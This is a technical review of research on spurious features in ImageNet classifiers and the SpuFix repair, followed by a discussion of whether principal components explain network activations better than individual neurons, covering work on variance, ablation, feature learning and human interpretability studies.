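Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of their spurious features, each from a different class, into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. It contains 75 photographs per feature, taken from the OpenImages pictures with the highest contributions. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to assign it to the class. For 46 of the 100 classes, the neuron method had reported no spurious feature. This comparison doesn't measure what the component search might have missed, because all 100 features came from that search.

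The score for each class is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random ImageNet test photograph of the class gets a higher predicted probability for that class than a random spurious photograph, which doesn't contain the object. With 50 test photographs and 75 spurious ones there are 3,750 pairs, so a network that ranks 3,000 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.8. A network that ignores the spurious feature should reach 1. At 0.5 the predicted probability doesn't separate the two groups, and below 0.5 the spurious photographs usually get the higher probability. The robust ResNet50 scored 0.279 on "flagpole", so it usually gave a flag without a pole a higher probability than an actual flagpole.

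The mean AUC over the 100 classes was 0.630 for the robust ResNet50 and 0.882 for the best network trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, improved the results. The vision transformer ViT-B had a mean AUC of 0.850 with ordinary ImageNet training, 0.931 with ImageNet-21k training, and 0.917 when trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including flags and bird feeders, so a network can learn to distinguish them from flagpoles and hummingbirds.

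A network can have a high AUC and still rely on spurious features, because the score depends only on how the pictures rank against each other. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned, had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but still classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). For "puck", the same network had an AUC of 0.69 and classified all the spurious photographs as pucks. The puck is often tiny or invisible in ImageNet's photographs, so the network had learned to recognise ice hockey players and the edge of the rink instead.

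The way the researchers selected the photographs may also affect the ranking of networks. They required each photograph to fool at least two of four classifiers, which puts those four at a disadvantage. ConvNeXt-B, one of the four, scored 0.802, while an ordinary ResNet50 that was not used in the selection scored 0.851 despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Differences in training could also explain the gap.

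### Repairing a classifier with SpuFix

Once a component has been labelled spurious, its contribution can simply be left out of the logit. Neuhaus and colleagues call this repair SpuFix. If S is the set of spurious components for a class, the new logit is

f_SpuFix(x) = f(x) − Σ max(αⱼ(x), 0), summed over the components j in S

SpuFix removes only positive contributions, which count as evidence for the class. It requires no retraining and no labels beyond those for the components.

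SpuFix works best for cues that appear in a minority of the training photographs. In the earlier example, a feeder adds 3 to the "hummingbird" logit. SpuFix reduces this effect to 0.3 if 10% of the training photographs show a feeder, but only to 2.7 if 90% do.

On the robust ResNet50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. The AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 for 49 of them. For "bookshop", where the spurious feature is a shopfront, the AUC rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Some of the lost accuracy came from photographs that the network had classified correctly only because of a spurious feature. In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the object is often not visible in the cropped test image.

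These results are partly circular, since the same components that SpuFix suppresses also helped select the test photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten more pictures for each of three classes, without using components or model predictions to choose them:

| Class | Spurious feature | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Mean probability before | Mean probability after |
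|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola | Buildings or canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole | US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

A wrong answer here means the network predicted the listed class. Thirty pictures are a small sample, but the reduction is large and does not depend on how the researchers built Spurious ImageNet.

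### Transferring the repair to other networks

Another network has different neurons, so the original components cannot be used in it directly. But both networks can process the same training photographs. Let ψ̃(x) be the second network's weighted activation vector and m̃ its mean over the class. The direction in the second network that matches component j is

bⱼ = Σ (ψ̃(x) − m̃)αⱼ(x), summed over the class's training images and scaled to length 1

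Photographs with a strong feeder contribution in the first network pull bⱼ towards their activation vectors in the second. The vector bⱼ is the direction in the second network whose scores have the greatest covariance with the original contributions. If the two networks are the same, the formula returns the original component, possibly with its sign flipped, which does not affect its contribution.

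In a new network, the matching directions for different spurious components need not be at right angles. Simply projecting onto each one could then count their overlap twice. Neuhaus and colleagues instead put the directions into the columns of a matrix B and calculate all their coefficients together:

p(x) = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ(ψ̃(x) − m̃)

The contribution of direction j is pⱼ(x) times the sum of the entries of bⱼ. If this contribution is positive, SpuFix subtracts it from the logit.

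| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 used for the search | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet50 of Singla and Feizi | 57.9% | 57.2% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ResNet50 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ResNet101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
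| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G, trained on several large collections | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair transferred almost perfectly to the other robust ResNet50. Gains on ordinary networks were much smaller, and most of the strongest networks gained less than 0.01. These networks have less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the small gains, since ConvNeXt-L started at 0.803 and gained only 0.016. The matching direction may capture only part of how another network represents the feature. Still, the repair barely reduces accuracy, and Neuhaus and colleagues recommend it for any ImageNet classifier. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect classifiers, notes that less is known about how well such repairs work when these factors change.

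### Later work

Several later studies have reused the photographs or the list of classes without using PCA to find new features. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) used Spurious ImageNet to test methods that detect when an image belongs to none of a network's classes. With a ResNet-50, the simplest method, which relies on the highest class probability, reached an AUC of 83.1%, and their own reached 85.3%. These figures are not comparable with the mean AUCs above, because they measure how well one score separates spurious photographs from ordinary ones across all 100 classes together, while the mean AUCs use the probability of each class separately. When Zohrabi and colleagues set their detector to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, it also accepted 58% of the spurious ones.

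Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, included 50 of the spurious features in a test of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. CLIP can be used to classify images by comparing them with a text description of each class, or by training a linear classifier on its image vectors. Spurious features affected the first method less than the second. This supports the view that the ImageNet photographs are a major source of the problem, since the first method involves no training on them.

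*SpurLens* (2025) uses Spurious ImageNet's 100 classes to look for spurious cues in language models that accept images, including Qwen-3.5-9B, released in 2026. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) replaces the photographs with generated pictures, which fooled four classifiers more often than the photographs did in every class tested except "flagpole".

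*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), by three members of the original team, uses a classifier to guide an image generator to visualise both neurons and spurious features. Because the generator keeps the pictures realistic, this approach could reduce the need for a robust network.

PCA is not the only way to find such features. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, read them from the class weights of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. CLIP represents words in the same space as images, so they can measure how closely a class's weights match a concept such as "firemen". They rank concepts by

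score = wₖᵀc − minₗ wₗᵀc

where c is the vector for the concept, wₖ is the weight vector of the class and the minimum is over all classes l. A high score means that the concept matches this class much better than the class it matches least. Before ranking, they remove concepts that are related to any of the classes themselves.

"Firemen" was among the top concepts for "fire truck". To test this cue, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl, and a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the bird in all of them. When they generated pictures of peafowl with firemen, the model recognised the bird in only 5.3% and classified 93.4% as fire trucks. The method gives the cue in words, whereas with class-wise PCA someone has to look at the pictures and work out what each component responds to. It can also find cues that do not vary among the photographs of a class. But unlike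 class-wise PCA, it needs a model that represents images and text in the same space, and it can find only cues that are on its list of concepts.

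## Whether high-variance components are the ones the network uses

The usual argument for studying components is that a few of them hold most of a layer's variance, and that the directions along which the activations vary most also matter most to the network's output. By this reasoning, someone who has time to look at only fifty directions will learn more from the top fifty components than from any fifty neurons.

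The top components always hold at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, but the difference may be small, and the network may make little use of that variance.

### How concentrated the variance is

Dey and colleagues measured how concentrated the variance is in every layer of AlexNet. In fc1, a layer with 4,096 neurons, the top 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance. It takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons, or 68% of the layer, to account for the same share.

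The components were certain to do at least as well as the neurons. If AlexNet's neurons were uncorrelated, the components would be the neurons themselves and the two counts would be equal. The size of the gap shows that the activations of neurons in fc1 rise and fall together to a large extent.

Part of the gap comes from the way of counting, however. Each neuron gets credit only for its own variance, although a neuron that is correlated with others also provides information about them. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Ten directions then account for these shares of the total variance:

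| Ten directions | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Ten neurons, own variance only | 10% |
| Ten neurons, including what they predict about the other 90 | 32% |
| Top ten components | 37% |

Crediting the neurons with what they predict reduces the components' lead from 27 percentage points to 5. The correlations in AlexNet are surely less uniform, so the figures for fc1 could be quite different, but the same calculation would be easy to run on that layer.

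In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on randomly chosen neurons from the penultimate layer of ResNet50 for new tasks, such as telling apart 102 kinds of flowers. They then trained probes on the scores of the same number of top principal components. The components did better when the probes used less than about 20% of the layer, or 400 directions. Above that, the random neurons nearly matched them.

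The number of neurons a probe needs depends on the task. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a probe on a random 10% of the neurons reached 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Reaching that level for the flowers took 80% of the neurons. Probes on the lowest-variance components and probes on random mixes of neurons both did worse than probes on random neurons.

The advantage of components is therefore greatest for small sets, which are the only ones a person can inspect. Nanda and colleagues picked their neurons at random, so the advantage might be smaller over well-chosen ones. The probes also measure what information the layer contains for new tasks, which ResNet50 may not use to classify ImageNet photographs.

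### Removing components and removing neurons

Ablation comes closer to measuring what the network uses. Dey and colleagues removed AlexNet's components one after another, starting with the highest variance, and recorded how much ImageNet accuracy fell. They did the same with the neurons. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons.

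But removing the top k components always removes at least as much variance as removing any k neurons, and in fc1 it removes far more. Removing 42 components there deletes 80% of the variance, and a disturbance that large might damage the network whatever units were removed. The result therefore shows that AlexNet depends on something in the deleted variance, but not that components are a better unit than neurons.

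A fair comparison has to match both the number of directions and the variance removed. Removing more neurons until the variance matches would take 2,782 neurons, so the network would lose 2,782 dimensions instead of 42. One can match both by shrinking the component scores instead of deleting them. Shrinking every score on a component by a fraction c causes a squared error of c² times the component's variance. If the top 42 neurons in fc1 held 4% of the variance, one could compare removing them with shrinking the scores of the top 42 components by 22%, since 0.22² × 80% is about 4%. If shrinking the components still did more damage, AlexNet would be more sensitive along them than along the neurons.

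Another fair test would use one set of images to find the neurons and the components whose removal hurts performance most, and a second set to compare them. Ranking neurons by variance may put them at a disadvantage, because the neurons with the highest variance are not necessarily the most important.

Dey and colleagues conclude that explanation methods for networks like AlexNet should not use neurons as their basis. Their ablation results only weakly support this, and their case relies more on the concentration of variance and on their user study. They also visualise components in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but they compare components with neurons only in AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

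### How much of the variance classification needs

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18 that classifies 92.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. After each of the network's eight blocks of layers, they standardised the activations, kept the first few principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the component scores. The nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an image to a class based on the ten most similar training images. The nearest-centre classifier chooses the class whose average is closest to the image. The support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with linear boundaries.

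About 100 components were enough for the nearest-neighbour and nearest-centre classifiers to reach their best accuracy after any block. In the first half of the network, adding more components made the nearest-neighbour classifier worse, probably because it began to fit noise. But the SVM kept improving until it had all the components, so the low-variance components in these layers must contain some information about the classes.

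From the fifth block on, all three classifiers reached the network's own accuracy with ten components or fewer. After the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of that accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach this level explained only 20% to 40% of the variance. Harley and colleagues conclude that most of the variance is unnecessary for classification, and that the common practice of keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance may be a poor choice.

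Harley and colleagues relate these results to neural collapse, a pattern first described in the last layer that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The activation vectors of each class cluster more and more tightly around their mean, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest. Harley and colleagues suggest that their ResNet-18 reaches such a state by the fifth block, because all three classifiers behave alike from that block on. This evidence is indirect, since they did not measure how tight the clusters were.

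Neural collapse offers another explanation for the 20% to 40%. If every class shrinks to a point, the ten CIFAR-10 classes become ten points, which span at most nine dimensions. In complete neural collapse, the points are equally far from one another, so the nine components have equal variances. Two components then hold 22% of the variance, and three hold 33%. The points generally remain distinct when projected onto two or three components, so a new classifier can tell the classes apart using only those. But the other six or seven components separate the classes just as well, and the network may use all nine. The low percentage could therefore mean that the class information is redundant, not that most of the variance is irrelevant.

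Equal variances would also make the individual components arbitrary. Class-wise PCA would find little in such a layer, since it analyzes only differences among images of one class.

### Low variance with a large effect

In the penultimate layer, a component with unit direction u and variance λ adds λ(wᵀu)² to the variance of a class logit, where w is the class's weight vector. A component with little variance can therefore still determine the output. Suppose the activations have only two components, one with a variance of 100 and a dot product of 0.01 with w, and the other with a variance of 1 and a dot product of 3. They add 0.01 and 9 to the logit's variance, so the second component accounts for about 1% of the variance in the activations but 99.9% of the variance in the logit.

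*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats explained variance and effects on behaviour as quantities that researchers have to measure separately. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured both for GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their top components and measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 47 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 47 equally likely tokens.

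| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Massive activations explain much of this. In GPT-2, they can put about 97% of the variance on one component, so keeping 99% of the total may still lose a large part of what distinguishes ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan give a conversion. If the first component's share is w₁ and the reconstruction captures that component almost perfectly, then

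share lost outside the first component ≈ share lost overall / (1 − w₁)

With w₁ = 0.967, losing 1% of the total variance means losing about 30% of the remaining variance, and losing 0.1% means losing about 3%. On this estimate, the version with 256 components kept 97% of the variance that matters for ordinary tokens, yet its perplexity tripled. Errors may have built up from block to block, but low-variance directions evidently affect GPT-2's predictions.

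Salfati describes a component's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, where sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts to a change of fixed size along that component. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added the same amount of noise along each component in turn. The average effect on the predictions across tokens was about equal for all 768 components. Salfati infers that importance is spread broadly, but the formula implies the opposite, because uniform sensitivity makes importance as concentrated as variance.

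The average may hide differences between inputs. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimates how much a language model's output probabilities change when one adds a small multiple α of a direction v to an activation vector h:

change ≈ (α²/2) vᵀG(h)v

The change is measured by the KL divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are, and the matrix G(h) describes the model's sensitivity at the vector h. Only a few directions had much effect in any one context, but they differed between contexts. Averaging over many tokens could therefore make such a model look equally sensitive in all directions. A fixed set of top components would then miss directions that are decisive for some inputs.

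Salfati also compared components with directions chosen to predict later activations. In Mistral 7B, a language model with 4,096 entries per vector, the top 128 components overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions in a middle block that best predicted the last block's output. Two random sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3%, if one measures overlap by the average squared cosine. However, the method that found the predictive directions, canonical correlation analysis, first rescales all directions to equal variance, so it does not favor high-variance directions. This makes the low overlap less surprising.

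### Simple features take up more variance

A network may also give some features more variance than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by training small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature had its own linear output from the penultimate layer, so the two features played the same role.

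*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one for about 5%. The network's weights can compensate for this difference. If each feature had a single direction, a weight about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten) would give the hard feature's logit the same spread as the easy feature's.

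A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature. Someone looking only at this plot would probably miss that the network also computes the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just these two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components. Training on additional easy features moved the hard one to even lower-ranked components.

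They also confirmed that the network uses both features. They took the difference between the average activations for inputs with and without a feature and added multiples of it to the activation vectors. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test input and left its answer about the other feature unchanged. A smaller change was enough to reverse the answer about the hard feature, as expected from its lower variance.

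Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways. It can build "exactly one of X and Y" from "X or Y" and "not both", or from "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", and each way leaves a different pattern in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the patterns that its inputs could produce, the imbalance disappeared.

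Features present in 10% of the inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. This is partly because a yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.09 if it is present 10% of the time and 0.25 if it is present half the time. A rare misleading cue can therefore rank low among the components even if the network relies on it heavily whenever it appears.

Easier features don't always get more variance, so one can't simply correct for difficulty. In a test with coloured shapes, convolutional networks without skip connections gave the most variance to colour, the easiest feature to learn, but ResNets trained on the same images gave the most to shape, the hardest. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, gave slightly more variance to the hard feature than to the easy one by the end of training.

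These results are not a reason to prefer neurons to components, because most neurons in the penultimate layer responded to the easy feature, and even those that encoded the hard one usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Ignoring variance would not help either. The network has two outputs, so only two dimensions of its penultimate layer affect them, and most low-variance components are irrelevant. The top components are a sensible place to start, because the easy feature that dominates them controls one of the outputs, but looking only at them can miss half of what the network computes.

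### Components that fail on new inputs

Components that reproduce a network's behaviour on familiar inputs may still fail on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on balanced sequences of brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this with attention, comparing each token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to determine how much weight to give each one.

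Friedman and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and computed their singular vectors, which are the directions of uncentred PCA. They projected the queries and keys in the second layer onto the first few of these directions. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training.

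On arrangements that had not occurred in training, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. The training sequences were nested at most ten levels deep, yet the original model often succeeded at levels 11 and 12, where a simplified version with eight directions failed. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

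The researchers repeated the test with four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time (one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel within a layer). The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was largest for characters in names that had already appeared in the program. With 16 directions kept in one head, the two models agreed on 75% of these characters in Java, and on as few as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

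The failures may have occurred because the training sequences did not vary along the directions that matter for new inputs, in which case computing the directions from a wider range of inputs might help. Another possible reason is that the new inputs require features with little variance, like the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, and a wider sample would not necessarily fix that. Either way, it makes sense to test a set of components on inputs unlike those used to find them. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time.

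### Features of the activations or features of the model

Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025) make a more general objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that methods that analyse one layer's activations in isolation find features of the activations, which are patterns that describe the data points well. Researchers want features of the model, which are the parts its computations use. The two can differ because activations inherit structure from the inputs. If all inputs lie on a complicated curve, the activations will also lie on a curve, even if the model doesn't use that structure.

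The main example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates x² for a number x. The output weights determine a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and only activity along that direction affects the output. PCA does not use those weights, so its components need not include that direction.

A smaller version with two neurons can be worked out in full. Let the neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum, which equals |x|. For four inputs, the activations and scores are:

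| x | Activation vector | Score on (1, −1)/√2 | Score on (1, 1)/√2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 2) | −1.41 | 0.35 | 2 |
| −1 | (0, 1) | −0.71 | −0.35 | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.71 | −0.35 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 0.35 | 2 |

The first component, (1, −1)/√2, accounts for 91% of the variance. Its score is proportional to x, so it looks like an interpretable feature, but it has no effect on the output. The output depends only on the second component, which accounts for the remaining 9%.

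The objection also applies to neurons, as Bushnaq and Chughtai say. It applies less to methods that also use the model's weights or gradients. In the example, the dot product of the output weights (1, 1) with the first component is zero, so calculating the contributions shows that this component is unused. Class-wise neural PCA and relevance-weighted PCA both include such information. One reader of the essay pointed out that PCA on the gradients would also recover the direction the output depends on, since every gradient in the ten-neuron example is a multiple of it.

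Other readers thought the conclusion too strong. They argued that a layer's activations seem a reasonable place to begin because they contain all the information that later layers receive from it, and that an intervention can then show whether the model uses a feature. Bushnaq and Chughtai replied that interventions give some evidence but not enough. Intervening on a direction close to a true feature would also change the output, and it is often unclear what the output should be after the change. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add that interventions test only the features someone has already found. Experiments on the components PCA finds will therefore not reveal a feature it misses.

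Some readers also questioned whether an explanation has to use the model's own features. If a model handles "red" and "square" separately, a direction for "red square" still tells people something true about what the model represents. Bushnaq and Chughtai answered that the same argument could be used to defend neurons, which describe the activations without error. In their view, the whole purpose of such an analysis is to work out how the model itself divides up its activations. They agreed that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

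This disagreement is partly about goals. Someone looking for misleading cues in a classifier needs directions that people can recognise and that demonstrably change the classifier's output. It matters less whether the classifier's computation uses each direction as a unit. That matters more for tracing a computation through several layers, and high variance is poor evidence that a direction is such a unit.

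Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) have since worked on an alternative that starts from the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split each of a language model's weight matrices into a sum of simple parts. They train the parts so that, for any given input, the model needs only a few of them and behaves the same when the others are removed, even in the combinations most likely to cause damage. They compare this to a singular value decomposition, except that there are more parts than the matrix has dimensions and the parts are chosen for their effect on the output. Most parts had a recognisable role, and the researchers used them to edit the model by hand. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, whereas PCA takes little enough compute to run on a layer of almost any network.

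## Whether people understand components better than neurons

A principal component is a list of weights, one per neuron. To interpret it, someone has to look at what it responds to and describe that in words. If people find this harder for components than for neurons, components may be a poor choice for explaining a network, however much variance they capture.

### Giving a component a meaning

The simplest way to interpret a component is to sort images by their score on it and look at both ends of the list. In a convolutional layer, each position in an image has its own score, so one can look at only the patch around the highest-scoring position.

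Another way to read a component is to move along it in steps, as Dey and colleagues did in their early work on InceptionV1, with an optimised image for each of 32 points. The images show what changes from one end to the other. They also tried independent component analysis (ICA), a related method whose directions can be read the same way. Along one ICA direction in the first layer, vertical edges became finer and finer.

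Interpreting one series took about two minutes. Dey and colleagues warn that interpretation is subjective, because people are more likely to notice a change they already expect. They published their own interpretations so others could check them.

They describe the two ends of a component as opposite concepts, with the average activation in the middle. The ends are opposite in activation space, but the things they show may merely be different. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and another to cars, and four photographs give these activations:

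| Photograph | Activation vector | Score on u₁ | Score on u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (4, 0) | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Faint cat | (2, 0) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Faint car | (0, 2) | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Clear car | (0, 4) | −2.83 | 0.71 |

The first component, u₁ = (1, −1)/√2, explains 91% of the variance. It has photographs of cats at one end and photographs of cars at the other because no photograph shows both, not because a car is the opposite of a cat. The second, u₂ = (1, 1)/√2, has photographs that clearly show a cat or a car at its high end, so it is polysemantic even though each neuron responds to only one thing.

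Sometimes the examples at one end of a component share no particular feature. In the earlier bird feeder example, the component contributed 2.7 to the logit for photographs with a feeder and −0.3 for the other 90%. The photographs at the low end have only the lack of a feeder in common. This is easy to spot in a histogram of the scores, because most of them cluster near one end.

After a ReLU, a neuron has only a high end to interpret, because every input that doesn't activate it gets the same value, zero. A component may therefore need two labels, one for each end, where a neuron with a single meaning needs only one.

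Labels based on extreme examples can also be wrong about everything in between, as Oikarinen and Weng found for neurons. They evaluate a neuron's description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new images. One could test a component's label the same way, by using it to predict the component's scores.

Dey and colleagues checked their interpretations against a known answer by building an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges. The filters varied in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). PCA revealed frequency and phase but not angle, whether they kept three components or six. ICA revealed all three, perhaps because its directions do not have to be at right angles to each other.

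Researchers listed seven attributes they expected to find in the first two layers of InceptionV1, such as edge angle and the contrast between green and red. With 16 principal components, they found five of the seven in the first layer and six in the second. They had based the list on an earlier neuron-by-neuron study of the same layers, so PCA missed some simple attributes that people had found by looking at single neurons.

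### Telling an ordered series from a shuffled one

Dey (2021) concluded in *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, a master's-level forerunner of the AlexNet paper, that components are easier to interpret than neurons.

 The 2025 paper on AlexNet tested this with 22 participants.

For each component or neuron, Dey and colleagues took points between the lowest and highest observed values and found the patches of real images whose activations came closest to each point. They showed participants two versions of this series, one in order and one shuffled. Participants had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in conv2, the second convolutional layer, and in fc1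 and fc2, two of the layers near the output.

The task measures whether people can see a gradual change. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, since people can say little about a series that looks the same in any order. But a person can pass without knowing what the component responds to. If the pictures turn from blue to yellow, people can order them by colour even if the component separates seascapes from deserts. Participants did not have to name anything, so the study cannot show whether they would have agreed on a label or whether the label would have been right. The test would not reveal a mistake like that of Neuhaus and colleagues, who labelled the "hummingbird" component as a bird feeder although it also responded to red flowers.

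A neuron with an obvious meaning can also fail the test. If nearly every picture in its series shows a dog's head, people can easily label the neuron but will find it hard to see how the pictures are ordered.

Part of the components' advantage may come from the distance between pictures, since pictures further apart in activation space should be easier to put in order. Each series ran from the lowest to the highest observed value, so the series for components spanned a much wider range. In fc1, the top 42 components explain as much variance as the top 2,782 neurons, so their average variance is about 66 times as large and their typical spread about eight times as wide. Shortening the components' series to the neurons' range would show how much of the advantage remains.

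Part of a neuron's series may also show differences that never reach the next layer, because the study used activations from before the ReLU.

### Turning the neuron axes at random

An older experiment favours neurons. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe an automatic way to label neurons. They collected images in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appears, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each neuron, they selected the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with the marked ones:

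IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A neuron counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

They applied this to conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They replaced its 256 neuron axes with 256 random directions at right angles to one another and counted the detected concepts again. The random directions detected 80% fewer. Smaller rotations lowered the count less, and full rotations also lowered it in two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet.

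The rotation removes no information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations, its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after retraining on the original activations. So the neuron axes are easier to interpret than typical directions, contrary to an earlier claim that random mixes of neurons are just as meaningful.

This is strong evidence against random directions. In a layer of 256 neurons, the weights of a random direction have a typical size of 1/16, so it blends a little of almost every neuron. PCA chooses its directions from the data, so they can be very different from random ones. Suppose that, in a layer of two neurons, two uncorrelated concepts lie along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and one varies more than the other. Each neuron then mixes the concepts, as does almost any random rotation, but PCA separates them.

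PCA can also do as badly as a random rotation. If the concepts lie exactly on the neuron axes and have equal variance, nothing in PCA favors those axes, and it may return any others. Nearly equal variances cause almost the same problem, and they are common among the later components. The result of Zhou and colleagues is therefore a greater concern for later components, such as the hundredth, than for the first.

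The principal components of conv5 are a rotation of its neuron axes, so they could go through the same test with little extra work. The test would have to look at both ends of each component, because the top 0.5% covers only one. It should also compare the first ten or fifty directions, since few people will inspect all 256. The count would still leave out directions that detect something not on the list of concepts.

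Zhou and colleagues' examples also show why it is risky to judge a direction by its top images. One random direction looked like a consistent head detector in the patches that activated it most, but over the whole collection it matched heads less well than a single neuron did.

The neurons' advantage may depend on how a network was trained. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of concepts that AlexNet's neurons detected. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Most later image classifiers, including ResNet50, use batch normalisation, although a larger ResNet had more detectors than any other architecture the team compared.

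### An automated index that includes PCA

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compares neurons with directions, including those found by PCA. It uses an interpretability index instead of human judgments. The index is the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that activate a direction most. The paper mainly measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network.

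Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against data from an earlier experiment in which people chose which of two images excites a neuron. LPIPS predicted people's choices fairly well in the early layers of ResNet50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, but did worse in later layers. They therefore restricted their main analysis to an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

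The best directions came from K-means, which sorts the activation vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored higher than the neurons and the directions from PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder. Klindt and colleagues plot the PCA scores only as a baseline and do not claim that PCA improved on the neurons.

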